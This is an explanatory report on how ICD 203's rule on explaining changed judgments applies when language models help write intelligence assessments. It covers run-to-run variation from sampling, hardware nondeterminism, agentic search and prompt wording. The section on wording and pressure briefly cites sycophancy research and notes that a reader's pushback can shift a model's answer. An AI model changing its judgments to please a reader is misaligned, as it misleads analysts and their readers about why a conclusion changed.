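# Run-to-run consistency and the explanation of changed judgments in AI intelligence analysis

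## What the standard on changed judgments requires

US intelligence analysts write assessments for the president, cabinet officials, military commanders and others, and they return to the same questions for years. When their conclusions change, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) requires them to tell readers about the change and explain whether it came from new information or from different reasoning about information they already had. The directive applies to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the other agencies in the US intelligence community.

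Those agencies have begun to use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model can give different answers to the same question on two occasions without receiving any new evidence. Run-to-run consistency is the extent to which its answers stay the same. When they differ, the rule on changed judgments is hard to apply, because the change may have no reason of the kind the rule's drafters had in mind. Researchers have studied this mostly through forecasting experiments on public questions. Very little evidence has come from the agencies themselves, so much of what can be said about consistency in intelligence analysis is inferred from forecasting research.

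A product is a written assessment that an agency sends to its readers. A judgment is a conclusion that analysts draw from information, analysis and assumptions, often with a probability attached. The directive has no name for the passage in a product that compares its judgment with earlier ones and explains any difference, so this report calls it a "change note".

### The seventh tradecraft standard

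The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence community, issued the current version of the directive, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. The directive contains five general standards, and the fifth includes nine standards for "tradecraft," the profession's word for sound working method. The seventh of these nine covers changed judgments. It is five sentences long, and most of them matter for AI.

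Under the first sentence of the standard, analysts must present each major judgment on a topic as consistent with previously published analysis, as a change from it, or as the first coverage of the topic. The standard does not define "major," but "previously published" sets the baseline as what readers have already received. An analyst therefore has to explain a change only if the finished product departs from the last one published, however many times she changed her mind while drafting.

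The explanation can be short, but it should avoid boilerplate and make clear how "new information or different reasoning led to the judgments". A line such as "this assessment reflects a review of all available reporting" would fail because an analyst could paste it into any product. The word "led" makes the requirement causal, so the analyst has to give what produced the change, not just a respectable consideration that points the same way. If an analyst lowers an estimate because a supervisor pressured her, but attributes the change to a cable that arrived the same week, her explanation is false even though it is specific and free of boilerplate.

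The directive sets a lighter rule for recurrent products, such as daily crisis reports. Their writers should note any change in a judgment but need not confirm that judgments are unchanged. This saves a lot of tedious text, and a reader who finds no change note in Thursday's report is entitled to assume that Wednesday's judgment still holds.

The standard's last sentence covers differences between analysts rather than differences over time. When two agencies reach significantly different judgments, they should consider the difference fully and bring it to the attention of their readers, whom the directive calls customers. ODNI's *Objectivity*, a web summary of the standards, puts this duty in the same line as the duty to explain change. The pairing makes sense because in both situations a reader has two official answers to one question and needs to know why they differ. The duty to report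 differences is also the closest the directive comes to addressing two model runs that disagree on identical evidence.

The seventh standard uses "should" throughout, and agencies may apply the standards in a way that suits a product's purpose and deadline. But the directive also says that all analytic products "shall be consistent with" the standards, and every agency must run a programme that grades its products against them. In practice, however, compliance has been uneven. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023), a review by the Pentagon's inspector general, found that three military intelligence centres and US Cyber Command had failed to train newly hired analysts in the standards during the COVID-19 pandemic.

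### The warning against clinging to old judgments

Requiring analysts to explain every changed judgment could easily make them reluctant to change their judgments. The directive's first general standard, on objectivity, guards against this. Under it, analysts should be alert to the influence of existing positions, and their analysis should not be "unduly constrained by previous judgments" when new developments show that those judgments need to change.

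Under the two provisions, an analyst can err by keeping an old judgment after the facts have changed or by changing it without a reason she can state. The provisions differ slightly on what justifies a change. The objectivity standard mentions only new developments, while the seventh tradecraft standard also accepts different reasoning. The natural reading is that the seventh gives the fuller list. Still, the drafters seem to have assumed that an analyst would typically change a judgment in response to an event in the world.

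Other parts of the directive help an analyst prepare for a changed judgment. When an argument depends on an assumption, the product should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, products should also identify indicators, which are observable developments that would alter the judgment if detected. An analyst who did this properly in March can easily write a change note in May, because she can point to the indicator that was observed. Otherwise, she has to reconstruct her earlier thinking, which people are not especially good at.

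### Seven probability bands

Whether a judgment has changed depends partly on how finely it is measured. For statements of likelihood, the directive switches from "should" to "must" and requires analysts to choose their words from one of two parallel sets. Each term is tied to a numerical range, called a probability band.

| Range | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
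| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The bands differ greatly in width. "Likely" covers 25 percentage points and "roughly even chance" only 10, so the words are a poor measure of how much an estimate has changed. An estimate can rise from 56% to 79% and remain "likely", while a drop from 56% to 54% changes the word. Neighbouring bands also share endpoints, so 55% is both "roughly even chance" and "likely", and the directive has no rule for choosing between them. Analysts who work only in words, and software that compares products by their wording, will therefore miss some large changes and report some trivial ones.

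Analysts also express confidence, usually as high, moderate or low, which is supposed to describe how solid the basis for a judgment is. The directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The distinction between the two remains unsettled. A 2019 research paper from the National Intelligence University, released by ODNI (2024), said that the agencies disagreed about what should determine a confidence level and that most products appeared to default to "moderate". The paper used two invented forecasts to show that the scales are distinct but not independent. An analyst could plausibly hold with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but it would make no sense to call the same invasion almost certain with low confidence.

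This affects change notes because either the probability or the confidence level can change. The seventh standard does not specify whether a judgment has changed when its probability stays at 60% but confidence drops from high to low, though a careful reader would surely want to know about the drop.

### How the standard came about

The history starts with the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. National Intelligence Estimates are the intelligence community's most authoritative products, but this one was badly wrong. The United States invaded Iraq the following year and searched for the weapons in vain. According to the National Intelligence University paper, the estimate was among several of that period that used confidence language without explaining it.

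Congress responded to that failure and to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created the post of Director of National Intelligence and required reviews of the tradecraft in intelligence products, including whether analysts had properly expressed their uncertainty. The first ICD 203 followed on 21 June 2007, under Director Mike McConnell, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recorded at the time in *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. It already had a standard on consistency over time and explaining changes. James Clapper signed its replacement on 2 January 2015, and the wording now in force dates from then.

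ODNI has amended the 2015 text twice, but neither amendment concerns the seventh standard. One gave new responsibilities to the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and politicisation. DoD OIG dates this amendment to 21 December 2022. The scanned copy on ODNI's website reads "21 January 2022", which is impossible because the amendment cites a memorandum of August 2022. The other amendment, from June 2023, obliges agency heads to make sure that analysts receive annual training in the standards. It was prompted by a law of 23 December 2022, which CustomsMobile reproduces among its copies of notes to the US Code. The law called for annual training programmes within 180 days, by 21 June 2023.

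There is no public sign of a revision in 2025 or 2026, but the evidence is limited. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes ICD 203, but it carries a notice that policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction", and ODNI no longer updates the archived page. FAS's independent list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows 2025 amendments to two personnel directives and none to ICD 203. However, it also omits the 2022 and 2023 amendments, so it is weak evidence that ICD 203 has not been revised.

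Congress has focused on training. The law it passed in December 2025 has a section on annual instruction in the analytic standards (U.S. Congress, 2025). According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the matching section of the Senate's earlier bill added instruction on avoiding political bias. Neither section alters what analysts must write when a judgment changes.

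### Two changes by human analysts

The two grounds that the standard recognises, new information and different reasoning, each have a well-known example.

In November 2007, five months after the first ICD 203, the National Intelligence Council completed the estimate *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, and the government published its key judgments in early December. In May 2005 the intelligence community had assessed with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In the 2007 estimate it judged, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. The council used "programme" to mean weapon design and covert uranium work, excluding the enrichment that Iran had declared as civil. It judged with moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007, and said it did not know whether Iran intended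 at the time to build a weapon.

The document reports changed judgments unusually well. It ends with a table that sets the 2005 judgments beside the 2007 ones, so a reader can see exactly which changed. It also discloses disagreement, noting that the Department of Energy and the council itself had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme.

The reason for the change is harder to find in the public text, which did not describe the underlying reporting. President George W. Bush gave it at a press conference on 4 December, when he said that McConnell had told him in August of new information that would take time to analyse. New information changes a judgment only after somebody decides whether to believe it and how much it outweighs the earlier evidence, so even the clearest case of the first kind includes some of the second.

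The CIA's changed judgment on the origin of COVID-19 is a clearer case of an agency reinterpreting evidence it already had. In June 2023, a declassified ODNI report listed the CIA among the agencies that could not determine whether the pandemic began with natural exposure to an infected animal or with a research-related incident. On 25 January 2025, a CIA spokesperson announced that the agency now considered a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, with low confidence, and that both remained plausible. The Associated Press reported that the finding was not based on new intelligence. The agency had done the analysis under its previous director, William Burns. His successor, John Ratcliffe, ordered its release within days of taking office.

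ICD 203 does not forbid analysts from reweighing old evidence, and sometimes they should. But the public had very little information to judge the change by. The statement cited only the "available body of reporting", a phrase close to the boilerplate the directive tells analysts to avoid. The statement also combined likelihood and confidence in one sentence. However, a press statement is not an analytic product, and the classified assessment may have adequately explained the change.

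The timing made suspicion more likely, because Ratcliffe had argued for a laboratory origin for years and people look for other causes when no new evidence accounts for a change. ODNI went further in June 2026, when it published a report whose title attributes the pandemic outright to laboratory research in Wuhan.

Someone with the right clearances can, in principle, check a claim that new information changed a judgment by confirming that the report exists and using its date to see whether it arrived between the two products. A claim that the reasoning changed is easy to make, but there is no dated report to check it against, so checking it requires a good record of the earlier reasoning.

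### AI in the agencies' analytic work

Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports on a speech that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave on 9 April 2026. He disclosed that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also described AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic software. He said they would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that he plans to have them in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks in many steps with tools such as search.

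An intelligence report can be a collection report, which passes on what a source said or a sensor picked up, or finished analysis, which draws conclusions. Only finished analysis is squarely subject to the rule on changed judgments. The CIA has not published its AI-generated report, and neither news account identifies which type it was. Semafor reports that no human took part in the writing, while Defense One reports only that the agency used AI to generate the document. Until more comes out, the disclosure is evidence that the CIA lets models write some reports, but not that a model has issued an analytic judgment under the agency's name.

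The plan for coworkers is more relevant because whoever drafts a key judgment also drafts the sentence that the seventh standard covers. A tool that compares drafts with tradecraft standards would presumably check the change note too. The community's rules for AI add little so far. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, from January 2025, refers analytic bias back to ICD 203, which was written before anyone drafted with language models (an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief has called for an update). For now, a judgment that a model helped write has to meet the same standard as one that an analyst wrote alone.

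### Models, runs and an invented case

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The user supplies a prompt, which contains the question, any instructions, and any documents the model should take into account. From the prompt, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A run is one complete execution, from prompt to answer. For an agent, a run includes every search it makes and every document it opens. The pick at each step usually involves some chance, which is one of several reasons two runs can differ.

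Suppose the question is whether State A's army will enter State B by 30 June. An analyst gives a model the prompt and a folder of reports. On Monday the model answers 60%, which is "likely". On Tuesday she runs it again with the same prompt and the unchanged folder, and it answers 50%, a "roughly even chance".

Some of the drop could be legitimate, because the deadline is a day closer and the army has not moved. Suppose that Monday fell 60 days before the deadline and that the risk is the same every day. A 60% chance of invasion means a 40% chance that all 60 days pass quietly. After one quiet day, the chance that the remaining 59 also pass quietly is 0.4 raised to the power 59/60, or about 40.6%, so the probability of invasion should have fallen to about 59.4%. The passing of a quiet day therefore explains about half a point of the ten-point drop.

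The analyst has to explain a changed judgment only if she published the earlier one. If she didn't publish Monday's figure, she can treat the two runs as two drafts. If she published "likely" on Monday and later publishes "roughly even chance," the directive requires her to state that the judgment has changed and explain why. The lighter rule for daily crisis reports doesn't exempt her, because it lets her omit the comparison with earlier reports only when nothing has changed.

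So she looks for the cause in the model's own text. Tuesday's answer includes the argument that the troops near the border have brought too little fuel for a long advance, which looks more like an exercise. The argument is sensible and reads like different reasoning, but the report about the fuel was in the folder on Monday too. Tuesday's run may have reached 50% because it gave that report more weight, or it may have been heading for a lower number anyway, with the fuel serving only as a justification. A third run might give 60% and never mention fuel.

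She cannot tell from reading the two answers whether they differ only by chance. If they do, an accurate change note would have to state that no new reporting has arrived and that the model's estimates vary by about this much between runs. The seventh standard has no category for such a change.

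## Why the same model gives different answers to the same question

The analyst got 60% on Monday and 50% on Tuesday from the same model, prompt and folder of reports. The difference may have arisen when the software picked a token, or earlier, in the arithmetic that calculated each token's probability. Agents that do their own searching can also vary because they may read different documents on each run.

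### From scores to a chosen token

A model's calculation for the next token ends in a list of scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. The scores, which engineers call logits, can be any number, positive or negative. The software turns them into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who use models to label text, gives in its usual form:

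$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1.

Suppose the model has written "The probability of invasion is" and only three tokens are in serious contention.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
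|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| 55 | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| 50 | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top-scoring token has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. Halving the temperature doubles every scaled score, so the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1. The ranking stays the same, but the top token's probability is much higher. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Two runs would draw different tokens 49% of the time at T = 1 and 23% of the time at T = 0.5.

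As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of choosing the highest-scoring token approaches 100%. The formula does not work at exactly zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token without a random draw, a method called greedy decoding. Two related settings, top-k and top-p, discard the least likely tokens before the draw.

A model usually writes out some reasoning before its forecast, and every token of that reasoning affects the scores of the tokens that follow. If Monday's run opened with the number of troops and Tuesday's with the fuel shortage, the scores for "50" and "60" could be quite different by the time each run reached its estimate. Longer answers also give two runs more chances to diverge. If the runs had a 99.9% chance of agreeing at each token, they would get through 1,000 tokens without diverging only about 37% of the time.

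### Rounding, addition and server load

On most servers, a model can give different answers to the same question even at a temperature of zero, which removes the random draw. Horace He explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025.

The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. The total depends on the order of addition. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

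He argues that a popular explanation for the changing order is mostly wrong for language models. According to that explanation, a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, adds up the results from its many parallel cores in whatever order they finish. But for a given workload, the software that generates text adds in a fixed order. When he repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last bit.

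But the workload varies. To save time, a server groups requests from many users into a batch and processes them together. Each core can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine the partial totals at the end, which changes the order of addition. A prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at a busy hour and a quiet one. The difference depends on the size of the batch, which the user can neither see nor control, and not on the content of other users' prompts.

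The resulting differences are usually far too small to change which token has the highest score, but they can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

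The laboratory then rewrote the relevant software so that it adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Later work has reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

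Even the repaired software gives repeatable results only on the same equipment. He notes that a different GPU or software version may return a different value for the same calculation. Analysts follow some questions for longer than most computing centres keep their machines unchanged.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary from run to run. They ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, from Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, on four types of GPU. Each model answered ten exam questions fifty times, in batches with other questions chosen at random. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the fifty runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. It grew with batch size but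 differed little between models or GPUs.

Softmax, the formula that converts a model's token scores into probabilities, explains the pattern. The scores vary by similar amounts at every probability level, but the same change in score shifts a probability less when it is near 0% or 100%. With two candidate tokens, raising one token's score by 0.1 lifts its probability from 50% to 52.5%, but from 99% only to 99.1%.

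The range from 0.2 to 0.8 refers to the probability of a token, not to the forecast that the token expresses. A model with a 99% chance of writing "50" will almost always give the same forecast, even though the event itself is uncertain. If the model is evenly split between "5" and "10", its forecast will often change between runs, even though both numbers mean the event is unlikely.

Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding will also affect text generated at temperatures above zero. They are right, but the effect is probably small compared with that of the random draw. In the three-token example, two runs at T = 1 disagree about half the time, and changing one probability by a couple of percentage points hardly affects that. Rounding matters most to people who set the temperature to zero and expect identical answers.

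### What providers let users control

Commercial providers promise little repeatability, and some have removed the temperature setting from their newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October, can fail if they set temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists the same settings among those that return an error. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested a wide range of models and found 33, from more than one company, that rejected or ignored a request for temperature zero, so each of their answers was a single random draw.

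Even where the temperature setting still works, Anthropic's documentation warns that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic", as quoted in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models.

Some providers also accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws so that a user can, in theory, repeat a run at any temperature. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only a "best effort". It says outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, the settings and an identifier for the company's server configuration match. Microsoft's *reproducible output* warns that some variability is "not uncommon" even then. The software library LangChain describes the seed for Google's models in similar terms. OpenAI may also be retiring the option. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Is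 the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that one interface marks the seed as deprecated and that another does not offer it.

Exact repetition is therefore realistic mainly for an organisation that runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own servers. The organisation would also need to turn on a deterministic mode and keep the hardware and software fixed.

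### Different words and different judgments

Eight answers gave Feynman's birthplace as New York City and 992 gave Queens, which is part of the city, so the two answers did not contradict each other. Studies that count distinct texts can make a model's conclusions look much less consistent than they are.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts twenty or thirty times each to two small models, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini on the company's servers and Meta's llama3.1-8b on a local machine. Nicholson then divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature zero, this ratio averaged 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, or about seven and three different texts in thirty runs. At a temperature of 0.7, it averaged 0.99 for both, so nearly every run produced a new text.

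The llama figure is close to the minimum of 0.03, which a model would score if it repeated one text thirty times. The small excess is still puzzling, because Nicholson ran that model one request at a time with fixed seeds, so changes in server load cannot explain it.

The prompts asked for things like gardening advice, a haiku about rain or the plot of a novel, and Nicholson acknowledges that the measure counts a harmless paraphrase as a new answer. A model could therefore score 0.99 even if its conclusions never change. Conversely, two intelligence assessments could be identical except for a "60%" in one and a "50%" in the other. To tell whether a judgment has changed, an analyst has to compare the conclusions, meaning the probability, the probability band and the level of confidence.

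Programming tasks offer a clearer test than essays do, because the finished code either works or fails, so a changed result can't be just a change in wording. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared AI agents' first attempts under two set-ups that were identical until after that attempt, both at temperature zero. With one model, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. With a second model, 104 of 820 (12.7%) did.

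The instability can be hard to see in an overall score. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet the standard deviation of its overall score (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was only 0.94 points on a 100-point scale, because gains on some cases offset losses on others. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of chip-design tasks, likewise found standard deviations between 0.73 and 2.53 points when three Anthropic models each repeated a 60-task test three times.

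This offsetting does not help an analyst who has one question about State A's army. A benchmark score that varies by only a point or two between runs is therefore poor evidence that a model will give her the same answer each time. The coding results apply only loosely to her case, though, because a coding agent takes many steps and one mistake can make the whole task fail. A model that reads a fixed folder and gives a single probability may well be more consistent.

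### What a temperature of zero hides

Suppose an agency solves the rounding problem, so that every run at temperature zero returns 60%. In the three-token example, the model still gives "55" and "50" a combined probability of a third, but greedy decoding discards that information. An analyst who sees only the answers could not distinguish this model from one that had a 99% chance of writing "60".

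The greedy answer also isn't always the one the model would give most often. For example, a model might open its reasoning with troop numbers (a 40% chance), fuel (35%) or diplomacy (25%), where the first opening leads to a forecast of 60% and the other two lead to 50%. At temperature zero, the software always picks troop numbers and reports 60%. At T = 1, six runs in ten would report 50%.

Miller, whom Didenko and colleagues quote, makes the statistical version of this argument, warning that a lower temperature may bias the result or may only turn variance that repetition can reduce into variance that it can't. Suppose a model takes a test of true/false questions, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With one answer to each question at T = 1, the variance of the scores is 1/4. Differences between questions contribute 1/12 of this, and randomness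 in the model's answers contributes the other 1/6, which a tester can reduce by repeating the test and averaging. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, so repeating the test can't reduce it.

The bias appears when the model is right more often than wrong. If the number of questions at each probability of a correct answer is proportional to that probability, the model's true average score is 2/3. At temperature zero the measured average rises to 3/4, because the model always gets a question right if it had a better than even chance of doing so.

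An experiment with game-playing agents had the same problem. *The Latent Bridge* (2026) compared two ways for a slow model to guide a fast one, through text or through internal numerical signals. In some games, all twelve greedy episodes were identical. Text appeared to be ahead in Q\*bert and the numerical signals in Seaquest, but both leads became ties when the software drew the actions at random.

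There is still a decent case for temperature zero. With fully deterministic software, an inspector could rerun an old prompt and confirm that it produced the answer on file. An analyst could add one new report to the folder and know that any change in the output came from that addition. But she would not know whether the report justified the change. If the model had given "60" and "50" nearly equal probabilities, adding an irrelevant document might also have changed the answer.

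### When agents search for themselves

The explanation so far assumes a fixed folder of reports, but some agents search for their own evidence. Such an agent generates its search queries token by token, like any other text, so their wording can vary between runs. A slightly different query can return different documents, which then shape the next query. Two runs may therefore answer the same question from different evidence, even though both had access to all of it.

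*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives a detailed example of a forecasting agent that records its probability at each step. The agent was asked whether the reference website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. The site did not display the name by that date. Murphy ran the agent on the question five times. Its forecast started at 50% in every trial and dipped after the first searches, then the trials diverged as its searches returned different material. The final forecasts averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

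The second trial ended lowest, at 28%. Its path was anything but smooth:

| Step | Probability | What the agent did or found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Started without information |
| 1 | 5% | Searched for the two names and noted that attempts at renaming usually fail |
| 2 | 65% | Opened a WorldAtlas page and learned of the executive order and of Google Maps' new label |
| 3–8 | 65% | Searched several times without a clear result |
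| 9 | 65% | Found that WorldAtlas uses static map images |
| 10 | 28% | Submitted, reasoning that such sites take one to three years to update |

In the other four trials, the agent missed the point about static maps. Those forecasts must have averaged about 64%, which is "likely" in the directive's terms, while 28% is "unlikely". The agent could also choose when to stop. If it had submitted its forecast one step earlier in the second trial, the forecast would have been 65%, in line with the majority.

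According to Murphy, the final drop, from 65% to 28%, came from the agent's reasoning and not from a new search result. The agent had already found signs that the maps were static, but it combined them into an argument against the change only in its last round of reasoning. In ICD 203's terms, the drop reflected different reasoning, whereas the earlier jump from 5% to 65% followed new information. That information was new only to that run, since the executive order dated from January.

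Murphy chose this question to illustrate disagreement, and its spread is far from typical. In his main test, the same model's forecasts on prediction-market questions had an average standard deviation of about 3 points between trials. The prompts in that test included the current market price, which would tend to make the forecasts more alike. Intelligence questions rarely have a market price, so their usual spread could be larger, but nobody has published a measurement.

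Search also makes an innocent mistake in a change note more likely. If Tuesday's agent finds a report that Monday's agent missed, its answer will cite evidence that Monday's answer lacked, and the analyst may mistake that evidence for new information. Checking the date the report was received would reveal the mistake.

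## Changes caused by wording, order, pressure and new model versions

The analyst who got 60% on Monday and 50% on Tuesday had kept everything the same. In ordinary work she would probably have changed something. She might phrase the question differently, or sort the folder by source instead of by date. A reader who disliked the answer might ask her to check it again, and eventually the provider might replace the model. Any of these can change the forecast, even though none of them provides new information about State A's army.

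These effects are also harder to average away than random variation between runs. If one wording pulls the model towards 50%, a hundred runs with that wording will still average about 50%. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) uses this idea to test macroeconomic forecasts by language models. The tester writes several prompts that ought to produce the same forecast, samples many forecasts from each, and compares the averages or some other summary. With more samples, chance differences between the prompts' results shrink towards zero. Any gap that remains is prompt sensitivity, a change in the answer caused by changes in wording or layout that don't alter the prompt's meaning.

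### Rewording a crisis

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models as advisers to the US president in a wargame: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Newer models have superseded all five, so the results are historical, but the experiment is still unusually close to the work of an intelligence or defence agency.

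The scenario takes place in the Taiwan Strait in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan advanced missiles, and China has answered with exercises that resemble an invasion. Chinese militia boats are crowding a US naval task force. The militia fire light weapons at a helicopter flying to aid a damaged American destroyer, and the US commander holds his fire. The model must then recommend a course of action in one short paragraph, in its own words.

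For each model, the researchers ran 20 simulations at a temperature of 1.0, and in each simulation they collected 20 responses to the same prompt. They compared the responses with BERTScore, which turns every token into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context, matches it with the closest token in the other text, and combines the similarities into one figure. The inconsistency score is one minus that figure, averaged over all 190 possible pairs of responses:

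$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{1}{190}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1 - B(a_i, a_j)\bigr)$$

Here $B(a_i, a_j)$ is the similarity of responses $i$ and $j$. The formula gives identical texts a score of 0 and unrelated texts a score of about 1. To interpret the values in between, the researchers altered a set of ordinary question-and-answer texts. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering clauses or sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning but keeping the structure gave 0.37. They took scores of 0.25 or more to mean that two texts differ at least somewhat in meaning.

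All five models had inconsistency scores far above what synonyms or reordering would produce. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most. In one response, GPT-4 proposed withdrawing the destroyer for repairs and sending no more personnel for now. In another, it proposed spending $200 million on automated defences for the task force and authorising the crews to use flares and sound cannons. This pair scored 0.73. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the OpenAI models' scores, but the scores stayed above the level expected of texts with the same meaning. Replacing the country names with colours made little difference for most models.

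The researchers then tested the effect of rewording the prompt. They wrote two alternatives with the same meaning for each bullet point and built 20 prompts by choosing at random among the three versions of each. Each OpenAI model answered every prompt once at temperature zero. The researchers left out Claude because its provider did not guarantee repeatable answers. The responses still differed more than texts with the same meaning should, but much less than they had at temperature 1.0. Rewording had about as large an effect as sampling at temperature 0.2, and a smaller one for GPT-4.

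This is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that equivalent rewordings can cause more inconsistency than sampling for most of the models. The closest result came from a further test, in which most models' scores matched those from sampling at temperatures of about 0.6 to 0.8. But the 20 prompts in that test varied the crisis (alternatives included Ukraine and Cyprus), the country receiving the advice, and whether the model advised or decided. A model should give Beijing and Washington different advice, so a good part of that variation was presumably legitimate.

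Even the smaller effect matters to an agency that sets the temperature to zero for consistency. The same prompt would then return nearly the same text each time, so if analysts phrase their own questions, differences in phrasing become a leading source of variation.

The score does not measure whether two pieces of advice conflict. One pair of GPT-3.5 Turbo responses scored 0.39 although both recommended contacting the other side, negotiating, and protecting American personnel. Texts whose meaning the researchers had deliberately changed, in one case from Americans working more hours to Americans working fewer, scored slightly lower on average. A reversal of meaning can therefore score lower than a harmless difference in detail. The models' relative consistency also depended on the measure. When the researchers asked them to rank 19 fixed options, ranging from a diplomatic visit to a full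 nuclear attack, GPT-4 went from the least consistent model to one of the most consistent.

### Rewording in later tests

Newer models look steadier, at least on simple questions. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 short stories in which a narrator does something morally debatable. They asked whether the action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of these questions, so its two probabilities of answering "yes" should add up to 100%. Averaged over many stories, the sums were within 6.6 percentage points of 100%, but opposite errors on individual stories could cancel out.

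Wording had a larger effect in a task closer to analytic review. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), models checked human forecasters' written rationales for specific patterns of reasoning. Across six variations of the prompt, GPT-4o's labels matched those from the original prompt 82.0% to 95.3% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's matched 86.0% to 92.8% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Still, if an agency used such a model to grade its products, a minor edit to the prompt could change up to 18 in 100 labels.

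Nicholson also tried synonyms and light rephrasing. At temperature zero, the share of distinct texts, counting harmless paraphrases as distinct, rose from 0.24 to 0.57 for gpt-4o-mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for llama3.1-8b.

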